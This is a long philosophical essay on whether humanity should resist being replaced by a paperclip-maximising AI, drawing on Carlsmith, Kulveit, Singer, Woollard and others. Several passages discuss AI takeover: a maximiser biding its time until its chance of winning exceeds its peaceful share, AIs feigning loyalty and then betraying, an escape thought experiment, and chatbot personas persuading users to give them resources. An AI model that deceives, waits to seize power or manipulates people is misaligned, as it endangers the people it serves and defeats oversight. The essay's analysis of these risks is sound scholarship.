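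Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, thinks a successor to humanity needs more than kinship with us. His *worthy successor* is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. The traits he looks for include consciousness and the capacity to go on developing new powers. If such a mind is possible, refusing ever to make way for it seems parochial. Few of us wish that earlier apes had prevented *Homo sapiens*. But the paperclip maximiser falls far short of Faggella's standard, since even a conscious one would pursue the same goal for ever. People who hope for worthy successors have as strong a reason as anyone else to stop it, because making paperclips would use up the matter and energy those successors need.

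Robin Hanson, an economist who wants humans and AIs to live under shared law, doubts that our values would last even without AI, since they have changed enormously over the past few thousand years and he expects them to keep changing. Our descendants will probably hold values that appal us, as ours would have appalled our ancestors, and AIs that we create and teach are descendants of a kind. On this view, much of the fear of misaligned machines is a fear of the future. If our great-grandparents had no right to stop us, it is difficult to see what right we have to stop our descendants.

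Carlsmith answers that people mainly fear an agent that will kill them and take what belongs to them, not difference as such. A grandchild who did that would be a murderer too. Most of our great-grandparents, by contrast, died of natural causes, after having the chance to argue with their children.

Unless they redesign themselves, our descendants will inherit hunger, pain, boredom and the need for company, along with whatever their parents manage to teach them. Values can drift a long way within those limits, as they have in the future Yudkowsky imagined for Akon and his crew, but hardly anyone expects our descendants to care only about paperclips. If ordinary drift did lead there, that would give us reason to worry about drift and would not make the machine less worrying. Hanson's comparison is much stronger for AIs that learned most of their outlook from us and live peacefully alongside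 us.

### Whether a cleverer mind would know better

A moral realist may hope that a clever enough mind would discover the moral truth, as it would discover truths of physics, and then act on it. Singer suggested something like this in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He thought that if beings who reason better are also better at taking an impartial view, there is some reason to expect superintelligent beings to do the most good they can without any special effort on our part. If so, trying to stop the cleverest mind would be a mistake, because it would know better than we do what ought to happen to us.

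The hope depends on there being moral truths, on intelligence being enough to find them, and on whoever finds them being moved to act. Bostrom doubts that intelligence is enough. A machine might also recognise moral truths without being moved by them, much as a con man can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. A paperclip maximiser could write an excellent moral treatise just because doing so would help it make more paperclips.

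We would also have trouble telling whether a machine had found the moral truth. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, yet hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future. A far more capable system could probably convince us that it had discovered what is right, whether or not it had.

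A more cautious proposal, from 2026, is to hand decisions to morally reflective AIs only under certain conditions. These conditions would have to cover what the realist's hope leaves open. People would want to see the AI change its mind for good reasons, including reasons that went against its own interests. They would also want a way to take decisions back, and would probably begin with decisions whose results they could check. The paperclip maximiser would fail a sound test because nothing could change its mind about paperclips, though it would try to appear to pass.

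### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his main interest is in why it catches on. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. People are also sad to think that machines will make their skills obsolete, and they dread the thought that machines might kill them. They like to be on the winning side of history, and the last few centuries have taught them that technical progress usually turns out well. A story in which the replacement of humanity is heroic or inevitable relieves all these tensions. Such a story can draw on many sources, including disgust at human cruelty and the idea that AIs are our children, and Kulveit expects people to keep recombining them until some version takes hold.

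One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideology of doom. The objection is fair, because a comforting belief can still be true. Still, Kulveit's account is a reason to give less weight to enthusiasm for succession among AI builders, who would probably find the idea attractive whether or not it was right. Horror at the idea also deserves less weight, because people don't like to think of themselves as replaceable.

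He also gives some direct counter-arguments in an appendix. Most humans want their children to inherit the future, so he expects successionists to need force or trickery. He adds that genocidal ideologies have claimed to understand the arc of history, so we should be suspicious of anyone who claims it now. His most useful point is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good. Faggella's worthy successor supports only the modest claim, and someone would need the stronger one to justify leaving a paperclip maximiser alone.

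### Dying out and being gone

If humanity disappeared and nothing worth calling a successor took over, what would be bad about that? Torres separates *Going Extinct*, the process in which people disappear, from *Being Extinct*, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether the state afterwards would make extinction any worse.

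On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children. If it used honest arguments and no coercion, and the species faded away over 120 years, someone with this view would presumably see nothing to regret, because nobody would be left to suffer from our absence. Torres holds a qualified version of the view but insists that violent extinction would still be terrible. More than eight billion people would die, and the last of them would know that no one was coming after them, a harm that ordinary catastrophes don't inflict.

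On a *further-loss view*, an empty world is bad in itself, even if everyone left it willingly. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of people dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent. The astronomer Carl Sagan attempted a sum in 1983. If humanity lasts another ten million years, people live for a hundred years each and the population stays at about five billion, then

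(10,000,000 ÷ 100) × 5 billion = 500 trillion

people are still to come. Bostrom's estimate, which includes digital people living in computers across the universe, is at least 10⁵⁸. Other further-loss theorists care less about the number of lives. They would miss music, jokes and friendship, or the unfinished work of science, or, like the philosopher Hans Jonas, the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility.

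*Pro-extinctionists* think that a world without people would be better than the present one. Some believe that life inevitably contains more suffering than it is worth, and others want to spare the rest of nature. Almost all of them think it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring about extinction. Those who want humans gone for the sake of the biosphere would not get what they want from an optimiser that used the biosphere as fuel.

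So premise 1 claims more than the charge needs in some cases and may claim too much in others. If the machine kills people, their deaths are enough to support the charge, whether or not an empty world is a tragedy. If it harms nobody and fills the universe with paperclips after the last human has died of old age, the premise is true only on some further-loss view. People who hold such a view face the problem of tiny chances again, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10⁵⁸ lives comes to 10⁴⁹ expected lives. An equivalence theorist never has to deal with numbers this large, which is perhaps the best thing about the view, but must accept that a universe full of paperclips is no worse than one full of happy people, provided that nobody suffered in the changeover.

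### Resisting with or without moral truths

If moral realism is true, it could be wrong for us to resist being replaced. Singer accepts this when he says he would side with the aliens. A realist who met a worthy successor might have a duty to step aside, however much it hurt. For the same reasoning to justify standing aside for a paperclip maximiser, paperclips would have to be objectively better than people, and few realists, if any, think so. The realist can also say that the machine is wrong, although this wouldn't change what it does.

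Anti-realists hold that no fact makes our goals better than the machine's, but this doesn't make the two equally good, so it isn't a reason to stand aside. Calling them equal would require a neutral standpoint from which to compare them, and anti-realists deny that there is one. The people of the valley may therefore still close the gate for one another's sake, which is close to Williams's position. But they can't prove to a neighbour who truly doesn't care that he ought to care.

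Savulescu finds this intolerable. He says that on Williams's account, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care, and anything could be permissible. Grau thinks this is unfair. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. But he counted loyalties, emotional habits and projects among those motivations, and he allowed imagination to change them. Most neglectful parents could therefore come to care by deliberating. The paperclip maximiser could not, so on Williams's account it has no reason to spare us. This describes the difficulty well, because it means that nobody could persuade the machine to spare us.

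In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer described Parfit's view that if there are no objective truths about morality, we have no reasons for doing anything. That conclusion wouldn't support inaction, because we would have no reason to stand aside either.

Someone who is undecided between realism and anti-realism can therefore still resist the paperclip maximiser. But a realist might have to welcome a worthy successor, while an anti-realist who is attached to humanity might not, and someone who is unsure could reasonably want more time.

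### Keeping the choice open

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about moral uncertainty and AI, argues for taking time to decide. If humans stay in control, they can think further about what is valuable and hand over to artificial minds later if that proves right. If they hand over now, or let a machine take over, they probably can't reverse it. Staying in control therefore has *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

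Some invented figures show how the argument works. Say that a human future is worth 60, a future under worthy successors 100 and a future under unworthy ones nothing, and that we think it as likely as not that the candidates are worthy. Handing over now is worth 50, and never handing over is worth 60. If we wait, find out and then choose, the expected worth is

½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80.

Waiting is also risky, because humans might destroy everything in the meantime. If the chance of that is *r*, waiting is worth 80 × (1 − *r*), which is still better than an immediate handover if *r* is below 37.5 per cent. This calculation makes the argument for waiting look stronger than it is, because it assumes that we would eventually find out. In the valley, nobody can undo leaving the gate open, but closing it is just as final for the forty farmers.

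Carlsmith replies that the same reasoning would let one group of humans exclude all the others. A company or nation that gained control could argue that it should keep all its power for now, because it can always share power later but can't recover power it has given away. A dictator could make an even stronger case, since he would keep the most options open for himself. Almost everyone outside the ruling group would object that the rulers will never decide the time is right to share power, and that the options being kept open are only the rulers' own.

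Part of Wei Dai's argument may survive because the people whom a ruling group shuts out are already alive and have a claim to a share in the future, whereas it is doubtful that we wrong a successor by not building it yet. This fits Kulveit's suggestion that humanity should first become wiser, individually and collectively, and leave any handover to that later humanity, because the people alive now have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after them. But once artificial minds with moral status exist, the difference between the two cases disappears, and keeping our options open begins to resemble the dictator's exclusion of others.

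None of this counts in favour of the paperclip maximiser in the valley, because the people there don't need option value to justify stopping a machine that is going to kill them. Carlsmith's reply matters for candidates who would kill nobody and take nothing that belongs to anyone, even if all they want is to make paperclips far away. We would need a better reason than the convenience of deciding later to shut them out for good.

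## Tolerating other values and resisting destruction

A successor that would kill nobody and take nothing from anyone looks a little like an eccentric neighbour. Most people disapprove of such a neighbour, and perhaps argue with him, but they leave him alone, and nobody calls this cowardice. If standing aside from some optimisers extends the same tolerance to something stranger, then advising it isn't always horrifying.

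### The people who like paperclips

Carlsmith tests the comparison by moving the paperclips into human society. He imagines a liberal country with a sect that appeared in the 1960s and has grown ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They store the boxes in their back gardens, and the richer members own warehouses. Other people collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television half drunk. A liberal asks of all these people whether they break the law or hurt anyone. If they do neither, the liberal leaves them alone and expects the same in return.

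Carlsmith explains this tolerance in terms of *boundaries*. People divide the world into spheres, such as a body, a house or a country, each under somebody's control. Some of our preferences are about respecting these boundaries, so that people deal with each other by consent and nobody steals, as when we want the paperclip-lover not to burgle our house. Others are about what someone does inside a sphere that is properly theirs, as when we want him to take up Mozart. Carlsmith calls these *meddling preferences*.

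Most theories that rank whole worlds from better to worse give their followers reason to interfere in other people's lives, because those lives are part of the world. Total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, is an awkward example. A strict utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason as the paperclip maximiser to take people apart, since their atoms could make something happier. So valuing the wrong things can't fully explain wanting to kill everyone. The paperclip maximiser lacks what Carlsmith calls niceness. A nice agent treats a person's wish not to die as a reason against killing them, even if it finds their hobbies pointless. Carlsmith doesn't let everyone's wishes decide everything, because some people, such as sadists, wish to harm others.

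If different values were enough to make an agent a threat, nearly everybody would be one. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience repeated endlessly, which Yudkowsky gave as an example of a worthless future. If they still thought so after careful reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Your own values may also change after a book or a love affair, so anyone who took this reasoning to its limit could trust the future only to their present self. Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, but his argument, unlike a liberal's, gives no obvious place to stop.

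### Waking up among the aliens

In the *Eliezer Yudkowsky* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yudkowsky tried to make Fridman feel the temptation to take over. He asked him to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to extremely slow-moving aliens, a position like the one an AI might occupy among us. The aliens' society does terrible harm, including something like factory farming, and Fridman could escape and stop it. Yudkowsky suggested with a grin that he think of this as optimising the world, not dominating it. He granted that Fridman was too nice to slaughter the aliens on his way out, and Fridman eventually agreed.

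Carlsmith notices how much the example depends on suffering, as *Three Worlds Collide* does with its dying children. He therefore imagines Fridman waking among peaceful creatures who spend everything they have on paperclips, and who don't suffer but aren't very happy either. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone. He might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't overthrow their government and convert their factories to making something he prefers. Yudkowsky had told Fridman that the point was a clash between how the aliens want the world to be and how he wants it to be. For a liberal, that clash isn't enough to justify a takeover, because people's wishes conflict in this way all the time.

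The two versions differ in whether there are victims. The farmed creatures never agreed to their treatment, and Fridman could act on their behalf. He also starts out as a prisoner, which gives him a grievance of his own that a visiting tourist would lack. The paperclip-makers waste a great deal, but only of their own resources. This suggests a *boundary test* of whether the agent crosses others' boundaries or only uses its own resources badly. If it only wastes its own things, other people may argue with it, refuse to trade with it or try to outdo it, but they may not use force. If it kills, robs, enslaves or tortures, they may use force, even inside its own sphere. How much force they may use depends on necessity and proportionality.

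A paperclip maximiser that takes the valley apart for materials clearly fails this test, so tolerance gives the people of the valley no reason to leave the floodgate open. Other cases are harder to judge with it.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Almost everyone agrees that a parent may not torture a child, even in the privacy of the family home. The boundary test can explain why, since the child has boundaries too and the parent is crossing them. Carlsmith expects the same problem to arise again once people can create suffering minds on their own computers. Owning the computer would not entitle someone to torment such a mind, just as owning a house does not entitle a parent to torment a child.

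But parents also tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often over loud protests. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), a reader called tailcalled argued that harm separates abuse from these things, and that societies settle what counts as harm through messy political fights. This is a good objection, because it means the test isn't neutral between moralities. Someone has to decide what harms a child before anyone can say that a parent crossed a line. By the standards of Yudkowsky's Super Happy People, every human parent fails the test. The objection matters less when an agent wants to turn the child into wire, because every party to the political fights would call that harm.

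The same reader also objected that almost any use of land affects someone else, as when a tall building blocks the neighbours' sunlight. The reader added that a powerful referee who enforced boundaries would encourage everybody to call whatever they wanted a violation, and that someone could create huge numbers of the simplest creature that qualifies for protection, then demand room for all of them. Another commenter, xpym, replied that liberalism was never more than the best way anyone had found to live with such conflicts without war.

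In Carlsmith's own hard case, the paperclip-loving sect is cleverer, harder working and better organised than everybody else, and its work makes the whole country richer and healthier. The sect grows fast and buys up more and more of the economy through honest, voluntary deals, until it holds more power than all the other groups together. Although Carlsmith stipulates that the sect will always respect everyone's rights, and that everybody else will keep a domain that is enormous by present standards, most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips.

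He grants that this would be wasteful but denies that it would be an invasion, because distant galaxies aren't ours. The contest looks to him more like two countries racing to settle an empty territory than one country defending itself. So he would allow the rest of us to compete hard for the galaxies, but not to treat the winners as we would treat an army that came to kill us. He also warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking for either violence or uniformity.

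How much is lost depends on whether the worth of a human future grows with its size. Suppose the sect takes 999 of every thousand reachable galaxies. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good will say that 99.9 per cent of the possible value is lost, while someone who thinks that a single galaxy has room for nearly everything worth doing will say that almost nothing is lost. John Locke held in 1689 that people may claim unowned land by working it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Whether one galaxy in a thousand meets that condition depends on the same question about size. If it doesn't, the sect's claim is too large, and taking some of it back wouldn't be theft. Carlsmith raises but doesn't answer the related question of whether a society could tax rich paperclippers to help many poor staple-lovers. But even under Locke's rule, the remedy is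 a fairer division in which the sect keeps a share.

One reader thought that the choice of paperclips biased the example. A mind that loved strange music might fill the universe with works that humans couldn't understand but could still admire, and an agent that loves something as dull as a bank statement seems much less likely to exist. If so, we may lose less by sharing the universe with peaceful strangers than the example suggests. Carlsmith accepts that minimal liberal rules don't guarantee much. People could obey all of them while love, beauty and even consciousness died out, so those who care about these things have to keep enough power to preserve them.

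The hardest case is the agent that Bostrom warned of, peaceful only until it is strong. Carlsmith can stipulate that his sect will never turn, but nobody in the valley can do the same for the machine. Let *s* be the share of the valley's materials that it expects to end up with by keeping the peace, and *p* its chance of winning a fight that would give it everything if it won and nothing if it lost. A pure maximiser has no reason to attack until

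p > s,

and it may wait longer if its chances are still improving. If peace would bring it a tenth of the valley, the danger starts when it has one chance in ten of winning. If peace would bring it six tenths, the danger starts at 60 per cent. Paying it more therefore buys time, but the payments also make it stronger, so its chances improve sooner.

If a boundary test considered only past conduct, this machine would pass along with the sect, and that would be fatal. A sensible test would depend on what the agent would do if it could get away with it. That brings back the difficulty of reading an unfamiliar mind, and a neighbour who merely seems sinister may suffer for it. Liberal societies usually accept the risk of waiting for an actual crime, partly because no single neighbour can grow strong enough to kill everyone else, but the people of the valley don't have that protection.

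### Whether fences will hold

Tolerance is also easier when people can enforce their boundaries. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in another comment on the essay, gave reasons to think that this might be only a temporary feature of our technology. Tiny self-copying machines that ignore boundaries could be much easier to build than machines that respect them or defences that stop them. In that case, no secure boundary would protect people from a neighbouring optimiser, and tolerating it would mean trusting it to leave them alone.

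Cooperation might weaken as well. A person who wants allies has to win them over by being fair or sharing the spoils, whereas an AI could seize more chips and run more copies of itself. Few humans can feign loyalty for years and then betray their friends at the best moment, because most people feel real loyalty and those who don't tend to be impulsive. An AI need not have either trait. Byrnes adds that an agent that keeps promises only while they are useful has an advantage over one that keeps them for their own sake. He takes no firm position on how decisive these advantages would be, and he thinks a capable AI could sincerely care about norms, since humans do.

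Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI, replied that two AIs could make a deal without trusting each other. They could build a third AI together, in full view of both, whose only purpose is to carry out the bargain, and then hand over their resources to it in small alternating instalments. Humans could use this method only if they could inspect the third AI well enough to know its goals, in which case they could probably have inspected the AI they were bargaining with too.

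Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks there may be a period when humans and AIs have roughly comparable power, as far as either side can tell. Fair terms during that period could give AIs with odd values a reason to work with people. But he admits that the practical benefits of tolerance often come from this balance, since only ethics would restrain a side that could crush the other without loss to itself.

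### Letting the rain fall

Some people leave things alone out of a feeling that has little to do with rights. Carlsmith's *On green* gives a sympathetic account of this feeling. The title comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which green stands for nature, tradition and acceptance. Carlsmith's model is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Other wizards use magic to keep off the rain, but Ogion lets it fall. The school where his apprentice later studies teaches that a wizard must not move even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

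People who don't share this attitude tend to interpret it as something they already accept, such as a warning about ignorance or about violating others' rights, or resignation to what nobody can change. Carlsmith thinks these readings leave something out. When he imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber, it strikes him as a failure of respect, though he doesn't think the tree is conscious and finds it strained to say that it has rights. The philosopher G. A. Cohen felt similarly about All Souls, his Oxford college. He thought there was some reason not to replace it, even with something better, simply because it already existed and was valuable. Carlsmith would also extend a kind of respect to a superior mind. If an emissary billions of years old arrived from an alien civilisation, he would be frightened and want to know its intentions, but he would also want to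 listen, as a sensible child listens to adults while knowing that some are dangerous.

Yudkowsky criticised this outlook in his short story *The Sword of the Good*. Its supposed villain, the Lord of Dark, tells the wizards that there is no Equilibrium, and that they use the word when they "don't want to bother" to help the starving and the sick. This is a fair criticism of anyone who praises acceptance while living in comfort. Carlsmith replies that the hero then kills a wizard on request and gives unlimited power to a stranger with good intentions, without asking whether there was another way.

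Carlsmith himself finds green too modest about how good the future could be, and he wonders whether it would have appeased the Nazis. Nature isn't much of a guide either, since it includes ants that raid other ants' nests and raise the captured young as workers. Saving the northern white rhino, of which two females remain, takes a great deal of interference. Someone who cares about existing things for their own sake has an especially strong reason to dislike a paperclip maximiser, which Carlsmith compares to an invasive species that spreads until nothing else is left. Even Ogion, who let the rain fall, once calmed a mountain to prevent an earthquake.

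Carlsmith illustrates the limits of gentleness with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park. Treadwell petted the bears, talked to them and said on camera that he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said that Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in costumes. Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from the footage, saw only boredom and an interest in food in the bears' faces, rather than kinship or mercy.

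Carlsmith agrees with Herzog only in part. He thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but wrong to expect them to return the feeling. An enemy soldier has fears and a family too, and we may still have to fight him. An electric fence would have kept the bears out of the camp without harming them much, so Treadwell didn't have to choose between respect and safety. His life also wasn't the only one at stake, and a resident who leaves the floodgate open out of reverence for the machine makes a similar choice for everyone else in the valley.

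AIs could be harder to read than bears. Treadwell imagined human qualities in bears, but companies train AIs to seem human, and an AI might benefit from seeming friendlier than it is. Feeling kinship with an AI is therefore weak evidence that the kinship is mutual.

### Leaving the lions alone

People routinely let predators kill without feeling much guilt. Lions eat zebras alive while rangers and tourists watch, and hardly anyone thinks the rangers should intervene. McMahan, Singer's ally against Williams, doubts that the usual reasons for this are good. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, he asks what we should do if we could let carnivorous species die out gradually and replace them with plant-eaters, or alter their genes so that their descendants ate grass.

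He accepts that trying this now would be foolish, because without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved, and more of them would die, more slowly. But he thinks we would have a reason to do it if we could do it safely, because being eaten is bad for the zebra whether a human or a lion eats it. Some object that wild animals are none of our business. He concedes that our reason to prevent harm for which we aren't responsible is weaker than our reason not to cause it, but it is still a reason.

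McMahan also considers the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that each species is sacred. He answers that species are rough groupings with blurred edges, and that he can't see why the ability to breed together should give a group special value. He adds that if no new species could make up for a lost one, it would have been better had the earliest species survived and ours never appeared, which few humans will accept. He concludes that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to disappear. When readers objected, he repeated in a National Humanities Center reply (2010) that his argument was "explicitly conditional" on not causing greater harm.

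One of those readers asked why, if the aim is to end suffering, we shouldn't painlessly remove all animal life. McMahan can reject this proposal because he thinks it is good for animal life to continue, but a mind that cared only about reducing suffering could not. Williams has the same worry about the ideal observer.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, political theorists who believe in strong animal rights, defend leaving the wild alone. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they regard domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. On their view, humans should stop building on that land and polluting it, but may send help after a natural disaster or during a plague, so long as this doesn't undermine the animals' independence. Giving wild animals full health care, by contrast, would mean trapping and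 caging them and training them out of risky behaviour.

Oscar Horta finds this picture too optimistic. Most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, and he compares their situation to a failed state, where outsiders would normally feel free to help. Cormier and Rossi note that if animals have rights, protecting them seems to require constant policing of nature, which most people find absurd. They agree that we should generally let predators hunt, but they argue that the better reason is the risk of making things worse, not the animals' sovereignty, because a community that can't cope with massive predation isn't competent to govern itself. Dan Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, also rejects sovereignty, partly because it hides the duty of human states to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He would treat wild animals more like the people of a protected state.

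Intervening against an optimiser can also make things worse, but that risk doesn't always favour waiting. Predators and prey have lived together for hundreds of millions of years, and we could still interfere a century from now, though many animals will suffer in the meantime. The people in the valley lose their only chance within a year. Unlike the machine, lions stop hunting when they are full, and when prey becomes scarce, they starve and their numbers fall.

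The idea of sovereignty applies well to the machine's victims, rather than to the machine. Donaldson and Kymlicka defend a territorial right because they distrust the idea that everyone may go anywhere. European settlers used that idea to justify taking the Americas, and Donaldson and Kymlicka call it "suspiciously convenient" for humans now. It would be just as convenient for an optimiser that needs everyone's land. The people of the valley are like animals whose habitat somebody wants, and a neighbouring town that helped them at their request would be supporting their independence.

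The ordinary policy of leaving predators alone also doesn't cover a lion that comes into a village. Rangers who would never save a zebra will shoot the lion to save a child, and almost nobody objects. We tolerate predators when they kill other animals at a distance from us. Among optimisers, a close parallel is Carlsmith's peaceful paperclip civilisation on its own planet, which has a better claim than the lions to be left alone because it has no prey.

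## Doing harm and allowing harm

Someone who leaves the floodgate open can say that she kills nobody. If the machine takes the valley apart, the machine does the killing, whereas she would drown forty farmers by closing the gate. Her defence relies on the *Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The doctrine bears on premise 3, that anyone who can prevent so great a loss by doing something less bad must do so.

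In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard illustrates the doctrine with a mountain rescue. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two in your car will die. She thinks you may drive on. Now suppose the boulder blocks your road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. You would again save two people and lose one, but this time she thinks you must give up the rescue.

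A believer in the doctrine can accept premise 3 as written, because it refers to a smaller *moral* cost. She can say that killing forty people has a higher moral cost than failing to save forty, and then ask whether closing the gate still has the smaller cost. She would reject the premise only if "cost" meant the number of deaths.

### Two cousins in the bath

James Rachels (1975) made the best-known attack on the doctrine. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to agree that Jones is no better than Smith. He concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a killing seems worse, something else about it explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the replies.

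Scott Hill replies that Rachels's cases don't quite match, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die and Smith couldn't. He adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm thinks we may kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, objects that Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes the same difference everywhere. On that assumption, another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse would prove the opposite.

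Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful. He distinguishes how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when unjustified. The police need less reason to enter your home without permission than your neighbours do, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Similarly, letting someone die may be easier to justify than killing, but a person who does either without justification may be a villain.

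So the doctrine doesn't make allowing harm innocent. Someone who leaves the gate open because she hopes to inherit her neighbours' land is in Jones's position, and the doctrine doesn't help her. It can help only someone with a real reason for leaving the gate open, such as the lives of the forty.

### Four people in the valley

Suppose the machine kills the people of the valley, and consider four parties connected with their deaths. A teacher in the next town could have driven over to help turn the gate's wheel, but stayed at home. A guard paid by the valley to watch the mill and raise the alarm went home early on the night the machine connected itself to a new power source. An electrician removed a circuit breaker that limited the machine's power. A firm designed the machine and switched it on.

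Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Agents do harm if they *initiate* the sequence, or *sustain* it when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they *forbear to prevent* it, or *enable* it by removing an obstacle. The teacher and the guard forbear, the electrician enables and the firm initiates. A merchant sustains the sequence if the machine would run out of steel without his supply, so on Foot's account he does harm.

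Foot's account needs a way to tell when a sequence is independent of the agent. Quinn imagines a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has surely allowed the death, though it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. Woollard concludes that the test is whether the sequence depends on the agent in the right way, not whether it started before he acted, but she admits that Foot never explains what the right way is. The guard is a similar case, since the valley seemed safe enough while he was on duty.

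Quinn looks for the agent's *most direct contribution* to the harm. An agent does harm if this contribution is an action and allows harm if it is a failure to act. The guard's walk home is an action, but it matters only because it explains why he raised no alarm, so he allows harm. The electrician's most direct contribution is pulling out the breaker, so he does harm. Quinn makes an exception for people who let an object act because its action serves their purpose. If you are on a train that you could stop, and you let it crush someone on the track because you want to reach your destination, he thinks you kill that person. By the same reasoning, an investor who could switch the machine off, but leaves it running because she wants the wire, kills the people in the valley.

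Other accounts depend on what would have happened otherwise. Kagan considers testing whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed, but he thinks such tests fail. In the guard's case, if he had never been born, the valley would have hired someone else, who might have stayed at his post, so the test makes him a doer of harm merely because he went home early. On Jonathan Bennett's account, agents allow harm if most of the ways they could have moved would have led to it, and do harm if most would not. The teacher allows harm because nearly anything she might have done that evening would have left the machine running, whereas the electrician does harm because nearly anything he might have done would have left the breaker in place. Bennett concludes that such a difference has no moral weight in itself. He suspects that killing seems worse than letting die because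 killing is usually easier to avoid.

Both tests go wrong when somebody else is waiting to do the same thing. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin watches, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most things Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, and Victor would have been no better off if Sassan had never existed. So on either test Sassan merely allows the death, although he pulled the trigger. The firm could likewise claim that it merely allows harm because a rival would have built the machine. Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that someone does harm only if they make a difference to whether it happens.

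Jeff McMahan deals with the removal of barriers to harm, on which Foot and Quinn disagree. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has placed. McMahan thinks that the jumper's enemy kills the jumper if he takes the net away, but that the firefighter lets the jumper die if he moves it to catch two other people. He holds that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs more from him to keep working or isn't yet in operation.

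One could object that the enemy's malice biases our judgement. Woollard therefore changes both versions so that the agent needs a net to save his wife. She still thinks he may take back his own net but not the jumper's. So we need to know whose breaker the electrician removed. He was withdrawing his help if he had lent it and had to reset it every morning, but he did harm if it belonged to the valley and worked without him.

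| | Foot | Quinn | Kagan's test | Bennett's test | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | allows | allows | allows | allows | no barrier removed |
| Guard | allows | allows | does, if a replacement would have stayed | allows | allows, by withdrawing his own protection |
| Electrician | allows | does | does | does | does, unless the breaker was his own and needed upkeep or wasn't yet working |
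| Firm | does | does | does, unless a rival would have built the machine | does, unless a rival would have built the machine | no barrier removed |

The guard receives little blame in the table, but he had promised to stay, and people in the valley relied on his promise. Parents who don't feed their children also merely allow harm, but nobody excuses them, because they are responsible for their children. The guard had taken on a responsibility too, so he has less excuse than the teacher, even though both only failed to act.

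### What people say about carts and rocks

Philosophers disagree about the electrician, which raises the question of what other people would say. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland describe three experiments, each with 240 Americans recruited online. Every participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. John either pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, or fails to put a rock in the cart's way. In half the stories John knows that Tom is there and could easily behave differently, while in the rest he doesn't know and couldn't have known.

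One group of 240 chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". Another group could also choose "enabling harm". The last group rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | "Doing", of two options | "Enabling", of three options | Should compensate (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowingly | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart, unknowingly | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
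| Removes the rock, knowingly | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
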